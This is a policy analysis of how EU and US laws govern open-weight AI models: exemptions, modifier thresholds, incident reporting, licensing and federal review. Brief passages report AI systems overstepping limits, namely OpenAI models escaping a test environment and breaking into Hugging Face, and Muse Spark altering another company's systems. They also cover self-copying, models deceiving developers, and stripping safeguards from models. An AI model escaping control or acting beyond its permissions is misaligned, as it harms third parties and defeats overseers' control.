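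The rules for models cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and whether the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate for language models is:

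training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. A model with 8 billion weights trained on the same text would take about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, enough to count as general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold.

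*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, and banned AI systems for generating sexual abuse imagery.

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | Duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
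| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Meta therefore has until August 2027 to make Llama 3.1 405B comply with the Act. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, so its duties for that model began immediately.

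### What the open-source exemption covers

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53(2) of the Act lifts the first two duties for open-source models, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. The Commission reasons that a published model is already fairly transparent, but that publishing it reveals little about the training data or whether the provider respected copyright.

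The exemption saves developers a good deal of paperwork. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for showing compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the documentation exempt developers don't have to produce. Developers use the form to record the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training method, data sources, computing power and energy use, along with any general-purpose models they modified to make it. Some of this information goes to companies that build on the model, and some only to authorities that request it. Signatories keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years.

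None of the entries covers how the model responds to harmful requests, the main subject of the safety card that Chae and colleagues drafted. A regulator could therefore receive a complete form without learning how often the model refuses to help with a crime.

Open-source developers must still publish some information to qualify for the exemption. At a minimum, the Commission expects them to describe the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. A decent model card would do this.

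The training-data summary may help with the "hidden heritage problem" of undisclosed influence from other models. In its template, the Commission asks developers to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data, though the answers would be hard to check.

### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The developer must not charge for any of this and must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. According to the European Commission, disqualifying terms include those that restrict the model to research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, require an extra licence above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

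Several well-known licences probably fail this test. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta. Moonshot's commercial agreements for companies that host Kimi K3 are a similar obstacle. The GLM-5.3 licence is harder to judge. Z.ai describes its condition as a security review, but the revenue threshold makes it look much like a limit based on company size.

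A developer can sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption. It loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment unless it is strictly for security. A model that requires an identity check to download can still qualify as open source, provided the developer does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

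A developer can include some safety-related restrictions in a licence without losing the exemption. Under the guidelines, a licence may generally restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. The guidelines also allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided these terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

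A ban on developing biological weapons would almost certainly pass the Commission's test for the open-source exemption. Google's policy for the older Gemma models is more doubtful, because it also restricts sexually explicit material, much of which is lawful and no threat to the public. A ban on training rival models would probably fail, because its main purpose is to protect the developer's business. A licence that satisfies the Commission may still not meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition. Developers who want both the exemption and a use policy would have a better chance with a short policy that ties each ban to a serious danger.

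### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk get no exemption, however open the licence, because publishing a model's weights makes it easier to examine but does not reduce the harm it could cause. Besides the ordinary duties, these providers must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that they will cross it, which can be before training has finished.

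A provider may argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the category, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. This is sensible for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The provider can argue instead that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects that standard to rise, and open models still trail closed ones by some months, so the argument may work for some open models above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

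Chae and colleagues point out that duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly above the threshold. The developer of a smaller open-source model can comply with the Act without publishing any safety tests.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission considers them a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

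If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be a third of that, or 10^25. A modifier who used 10^22 operations to strip out the safeguards would be at one-thousandth of the threshold, and so would not be a provider by this measure. Yet 10^22 operations is enough to train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B on about four billion more tokens. Removing refusals can take far less, and editing the weights directly may need almost no training.

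A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The example falls below both thresholds.

Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the new one does too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold now and expects more to do so in future.

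The rule exempts the great majority of those who modify models, who translate, compress or specialise them and could not afford a compliance department. But the computing power used for a change is a poor guide to whether the change is dangerous. A company could become a provider by using a lot of computing power to teach a model Finnish, while a hobbyist could remove all of a model's refusals in an afternoon without becoming one.

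Merged and distilled models are also awkward to classify. For a merged model, the Commission counts the training of all the models that went into it. Two models at 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the systemic-risk threshold, but a merge of them would count as 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Merging takes little computing, and it is unclear whether a hobbyist who did it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. For a distilled model, the count leaves out the training of the model it imitates, so a developer could copy many of a frontier model's abilities and stay below the threshold.

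### What else could catch a stripped model

The one-third figure is only an indicator. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's systemic risk and so made the modifier a provider. The wording of the guidelines supports this argument. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above the one-third threshold. A modifier could reasonably cite that assurance, and the Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

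The original developer is easier to hold responsible if its model has systemic risk, because it must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission excuses developers from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that it expects them to plan for small, common ones. A developer that tested only the unmodified version would therefore struggle to defend its risk assessment.

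A narrower but much more direct ban began on 2 December 2026. It prohibits offering an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that builds a "nudify" app on an image generator with its safeguards removed clearly breaks it. The ban also covers a system without that purpose if such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result, the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, and users can get the material without "significant technical modification". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

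That last condition protects the developer of a well-guarded open model from liability for everything that skilled modifiers do to it. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether running a ready-made script that removes the safeguards counts as a significant technical modification. EU regulators may also consider that a model was released as open source when they judge which corrective steps are reasonable.

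A hobbyist who posts only stripped weights might escape the ban by arguing that the weights are a model and not a system, or that posting them was not a commercial activity. Ordinary criminal law may still apply. The ban does not cover a stripped language model that helps with hacking or fraud.

### Which deployers have to monitor

The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Its detailed duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

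Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system. They must monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

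A company that runs an open model as a coding assistant or an ordinary customer-service chatbot has none of these duties, and neither does a private person at home. Harbor-Clinic, the fictional model that drafts replies to patients for a nurse to review, is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device, so the clinic would not have to log its answers or report a dangerous one under the Act. If the clinic used the same model to rank emergency patients, every duty in Article 26 would apply. Some lighter duties, such as labelling deepfakes and helping staff learn about AI, also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

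The provider's description of a system can also make it high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a system marketed for broad use counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. To avoid this, a company selling a general assistant built on an open model would need to state clearly that customers may not use it to select job applicants.

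The Article 26 duties do not apply to deployers until December 2027. Even then, a high-risk system already on the market is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties, though replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

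These rules direct warnings to the provider of the system, which is often not the model's developer. An employer that builds its own hiring tool from a downloaded model is both provider and deployer, so it would be notifying itself. The model's developer may never learn of a fault, even if many other companies use the same weights.

The amended Article 25 could bring model developers into contact with the providers of high-risk systems built on their models. It requires each provider to have a written agreement with the model's supplier, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A small firm seems unlikely to get such an agreement from a foreign developer whose model it downloaded. Developers could make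 this easier by publishing standard terms and a contact for reporting faults.

### Who reports an incident, and by when

A serious incident involving an AI system is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office applies the same list to models with systemic risk and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights and a model copying itself to an outside system. These definitions leave room to argue about whether unusual cases qualify, such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

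| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider. A deployer alerts the provider immediately, then the authorities, and files the report itself if it cannot reach the provider | The model's provider |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
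| Deadline in the Act | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline in the Code of Practice | None | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| In practice from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The numbers are maximum periods. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and can send an incomplete report first. Under the Code, the developer of a model with systemic risk updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days.

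The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. Reports about the high-risk ones go to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. A company that builds on someone else's open model normally reports to the national authority instead.

Suppose a hospital's triage tool, built on an open model, wrongly ranks a patient as low priority and the patient dies. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital would have to alert the tool's provider immediately, and the provider would have to report the death within ten days. Neither would automatically have to tell the model's developer. If the model had systemic risk, the developer would also have to report, but only after learning that its model was involved. If the same model gave fatal advice through an ordinary chatbot, the deployer would not have to report it under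 these rules, and no one would if the model was also below the systemic-risk threshold.

### Monitoring weights that the developer no longer controls

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them after release, but providers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. The Code of Practice deals with this partly by listing other sources of information. Providers can collect feedback from users, set up channels for reporting incidents, pay people who find faults, and watch software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They can also record breaches of their use restrictions. To find serious incidents, the Code suggests checking police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

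Some of this would be useful and take little effort. A developer could search Hugging Face every week for "uncensored" versions of its model and test how the most popular ones differ from the original. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so looking more carefully will give a developer more to report.

Developers therefore carry much of the Code's burden before release. *Beyond the Binary* describes the Code as steering open-weight developers towards pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and developers should account for how they plan to release the model. One suggested precaution is to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually. The measures that protect the weights from theft end once the developer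 publishes them.

Since no safeguards yet reliably survive fine-tuning, a strict reading of the Code could make it very difficult to publish the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its refusals. Under a lenient reading, developers could rely on the best available methods, even though people who modify the model can defeat them. The AI Office has not publicly settled which reading applies, and its decision will matter more to open-weight developers than most of the documentation rules.

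The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. Developers who do not follow it must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says the recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Of these, OpenAI and Meta have released open-weight models.

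In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that hosts a closed model could comply by switching it off in Europe, but a recall of an open model would not reach the copies people had already downloaded. The Commission would therefore do better to use its powers before an open-weight release than afterwards.

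The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National authorities have also been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

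Outsiders can make up for some of this. 高 describes new channels for public complaints, whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and companies that build on a model and believe its provider has broken the rules. The last could be valuable for open-weight models, because a company that modifies or deploys one can examine it closely. But a complaint about missing documentation will fail if the open-source exemption covers the model. It would also be difficult to enforce the rules against a small foreign developer, since the exemption removes the duty to have a representative in the EU.

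### Compensation for people harmed

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to property or loss of data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still prove that a defect caused the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who shares a model, but a company that puts the model into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. It is less clear whether a free release counts as commercial if it helps sell the developer's other services. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in other claims, but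 it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, is among those now calling for new rules. He discussed with Jahangir how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies have contributed to an AI system. If an anonymous modifier strips a model's safeguards, someone harmed by that model may have a valid claim under national law but be unable to identify anyone to sue.

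## State laws in California and New York, and the US federal review

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act. California and New York have passed laws governing the largest AI developers, and California also regulates how developers license models that make images, video and audio. The federal government reviews some models before release if their developers volunteer, but it has apparently left out open-weight models. In each case, lawmakers have had to decide how far a developer should answer for copies of a model it no longer controls.

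### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a chemical weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

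This duty of care extended to derivatives. A fine-tuned copy remained the original developer's responsibility unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. Removing a model's refusals for $50 would have fallen far below those thresholds, so the original developer would have had to anticipate it. The bill also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause critical harm.

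The bill also required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Open-model developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The amendment resolved that objection but not the one about liability.

Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that developers would be less willing to publish weights if they were liable for other people's harmful modifications. Mozilla (2024), which had submitted comments with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

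The critics were right that the bill would have made it harder to release dangerous models openly. A developer whose model was dangerous once its refusals were removed might have had to keep the weights private, as under a strict reading of the EU's Code of Practice. But the bill would have affected few developers at first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open model at the time, took less than two-fifths of the bill's compute threshold. Hobbyists and small companies would have had no duties of their own.

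Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said it would impose strict standards on models based on their size without adequately considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then commissioned an expert report, which informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The United States Studies Centre quotes Wiener describing SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

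### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
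|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, including the developer's later training of the same model | Same threshold |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Same threshold |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
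| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services. Urgent warnings go to a suitable authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, how they use outside evaluators, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

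Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must also publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. An open-weight developer could put all of this in a model card.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in particular ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or through a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report harm from such a catastrophe. They must also report theft of weights or loss of control of a model if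 either causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions are largely the same.

These definitions are narrow. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because that bill would have required developers to report some failures of control that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A state has a much better chance of preventing harm if it learns of such failures before someone is killed or injured.

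California has since begun to regulate the people who check compliance. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. Better auditors could make developers' published safety claims more credible, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor.

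### Developers whose weights are already public

SB 53 treats publishing weights as a form of release, so open-weight developers must produce the same report as closed ones when they release a new model or a substantially modified version. The requirement applies at release, so a developer that published its weights in 2025 does not have to write a report for them now. Neither California nor New York requires it to recall them.

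Perhaps few open models meet the computing threshold. Meta would have had to train Llama 3.1 405B on more than two and a half times as much text to reach it. A more efficient developer could produce a better model and stay below the threshold. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is one-tenth as high.

Suppose an extremist group downloads a model that meets the threshold, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack that kills 60 people. If the developer learns that its model materially contributed, it would probably have to report this to California within 15 days and, from January, to New York within 72 hours. Removing the safeguards does not obviously end the developer's duty to report, because publishing the original weights may have contributed to the deaths. But the developer may never find out, because it has no duty to monitor how downloaded copies are used.

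The modifier would have no reporting duty under SB 53 unless they personally used enough computing power to train a frontier model. A deployer that only runs a downloaded model would have no duty either. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public, so a hospital or hosting platform could alert it voluntarily. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the anonymised summaries that the office must publish each year from 2027 would come too late to warn other deployers about a dangerous derivative.

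### Licence terms under the California AI Transparency Act

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, addresses the relationship between developers and modifiers in much more detail. It requires providers to put a hidden label, or latent disclosure, in images, video and audio that their systems make. Software can read the label for the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The requirement does not apply to text.

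As enacted, the Act applied to providers with over a million monthly users. According to a June 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), a provider had to require licensees by contract to keep its system's labelling feature. If it learned that a licensee had removed the feature, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

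They did not fit open-source licences. Suppose a developer releases an image generator under Apache 2.0 and a design studio deletes the labelling step from its copy. The licence allows such changes and its copyright permission is irrevocable, so the studio has complied and the developer has no right to end the licence. A reply to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, pointed out that a developer who terminated the licence anyway would be in breach.

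Legislators were already revising the Act through another bill, SB 1000. An early version would have required licences to allow termination and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, jointly opposed this. They argued that permanent permission lets developers build on each other's work without fear of losing access, and that revocation was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. They proposed that developers instead notify users of good practice in their documentation.

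Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called these objections misleading. He argued that permissive licences such as MIT let people add further terms when they redistribute software, and that the GPL already ends automatically for someone who breaks it. He also argued that the AI systems in wide use are not free software, so GitHub could not name one whose distribution the law had blocked.

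Kühn is right that a developer can add terms to a new release, but those terms could not change the licence on copies already released. A licence with a compulsory termination clause would also no longer give the permanent permission that people expect from MIT or Apache 2.0. Under the GPL, he concludes, a real conflict with the Act would require everyone in the chain to stop distributing the software. The problem was also more practical than he suggests, because Black Forest Labs had released the weights of one image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0. However, a model without public training data may not meet Kühn's standard for free software.

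### Notice instead of compulsory revocation

Newsom signed the final version of SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Under the text published by CalMatters, if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or notify the licensee of the problem. A developer using Apache 2.0 can notify the licensee and leave its licence unchanged.

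The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and sharing the system, including any modified copies, and to tell the developer which it did. If the licensee does not reply, or says it has done neither, the developer must report it to California's Attorney General. In the design studio example, up to seven days could pass between the developer's discovery and the studio's deadline.

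The statute now imposes the duty to stop, so the duty doesn't depend on whether the weights are copyrightable or whether the studio agreed to a contract. Those dependencies are two of the main weaknesses of privately written use restrictions. The statute also gives the developer, the modifier and the state a defined way to communicate, which is rare in open-model governance.

The procedure still depends on what the developer knows. The final Act expressly says that developers need not monitor or investigate licensees. A developer can do nothing about an anonymous modifier, and searching for altered copies will only create more work for the developer. Developers must also tell licensees about their obligations when providing the licence. For an open-weight model, the obvious method would be a notice in the model card and licence file, but people often lose such notices as they pass models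 on.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users. A covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. This probably includes a hobbyist who posts a modified image generator on Hugging Face, since people in California can download it. The hobbyist would have to include latent labels as far as technically feasible and offer a free tool for checking them. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that providers can now use a qualifying tool made by someone else, which should make the tool requirement much easier to meet.

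It is unclear how much "technically feasible" requires of open-weight developers. The Act says a label must be extraordinarily difficult to remove from the content. A developer may be able to achieve this for images that the original model makes, but users who control the software can switch off labelling before making an image. If regulators expected developers to prevent this, few open image generators could comply. A more workable reading would require developers to provide a robust labelling feature and hold anyone who removes it responsible.

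### Hosting platforms from January 2027

In 2025 another California bill, AB 853, added a duty for hosting platforms, which are websites or apps that let Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, even free of charge. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must not knowingly offer a system that fails to make the disclosures required by the Act (Mayer Brown, 2025). The duty applies to platforms of any size, so it could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

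The duty will cover many more models than legislators originally planned, because SB 1000 removed the Act's user threshold. When the Act applied only to providers with over a million users, a platform could concentrate on the products of a few large companies. Now almost any publicly available image, video or audio generator could be relevant.

Much depends on the word "knowingly". A platform that has never examined a model could reasonably deny knowing that it lacks a labelling feature, but would find that hard after receiving a detailed complaint. The platform could act on complaints and ask uploaders whether their models add compliant labels, which would cost far less than testing every model. A cautious platform might instead block downloads in California or remove models whose uploaders do not answer.

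Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, which the Attorney General or a city or county lawyer can seek in court. For covered providers, large online platforms and camera manufacturers, each day counts as a separate violation. Hosting platforms are not on that list, so a single unlabelled model may cost them much less than it would cost its provider.

The Act covers labels, not dangerous abilities. A platform could comply while offering a language model that readily helps with hacking. It could also comply while hosting an image generator that has no safeguards, as long as the images carried the required hidden labels. Other laws prohibit some of those images.

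### Federal policy from monitoring to voluntary review

The federal government considered restricting open weights in 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study the question, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

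NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act. It suggested supporting safety research, requiring audits where appropriate, measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, and setting thresholds for intervention. It assessed the risk that open weights add beyond the risks of closed models and existing technology. If the evidence showed serious enough risk, the government could limit access to weights or take other precautions.

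President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Some monitoring continued, including CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the US government has no public thresholds at which it would act. NTIA had warned that evidence of danger might appear only after developers had released the models. This happened with GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability CAISI assessed only after Z.ai had published the weights.

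In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of frontier models. The order provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency helps decide which models qualify. Developers that take part give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware reports that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

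White House officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. During a review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs.

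The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage among the unresolved issues. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview. They therefore had little chance to comment on rules that might later apply to them.

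The government can still test an open model without its developer's help by downloading it. The exclusion therefore matters less for learning what a model can do than for preventing harm, because officials lose the chance to ask for changes before the weights are public.

### The dispute over including open models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a developer from testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, escaped its intended limits during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that model less carefully just because more people could run it.

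Critics of such reviews say that testing a model's safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also fine-tune closed models to weaken their safeguards, or train another model on their answers. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning service and close accounts. Reviewers could answer the critics better by testing the open model with its safeguards removed. Developers already sometimes give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, so officials have experience with this kind of test.

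MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He accepts that determined criminals might still get them, but compares the ban to gun control, which can reduce harm without removing every gun. A ban would work better against American hosting and cloud companies than against people who share files directly. NTIA gives the example of Mistral, a French developer that released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party controls it.

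MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety compliance a condition of market access for Chinese models, and to use this as leverage in talks with China. The present framework offers little leverage because a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for a review by American intelligence officials. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

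The July 2026 industry letter against banning open-weight models, signed by more than 250 organisations, asks governments to address real risks through targeted measures. Slater (2026) argues more specifically in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should depend on what each person or company actually knows and controls. He objects to laws that assume one company makes a product, distributes it and can supervise everyone who uses it, but he does not want a general exemption for open source.

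Slater's main example is a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple can build this into its phones, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not have user accounts. Legislators revised the law to exclude people who distribute operating systems under licences that allow copying and modification. By similar reasoning, SB 1000 requires developers to act on known violations but not to search for more.

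MacCarthy and Slater disagree less than they first appear to. Before release, the developer has the weights, can test them and can decide not to publish them, so a duty to test then is consistent with Slater's principle. After release, the developer has much less control, and a duty to notify others of known problems makes more sense than a duty to supervise every copy. Slater's principle does not settle the harder question of whether officials should be able to stop a release after a bad test result, because the developer clearly has control at that stage.

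### Export controls and free speech

Export controls are one possible way to stop a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

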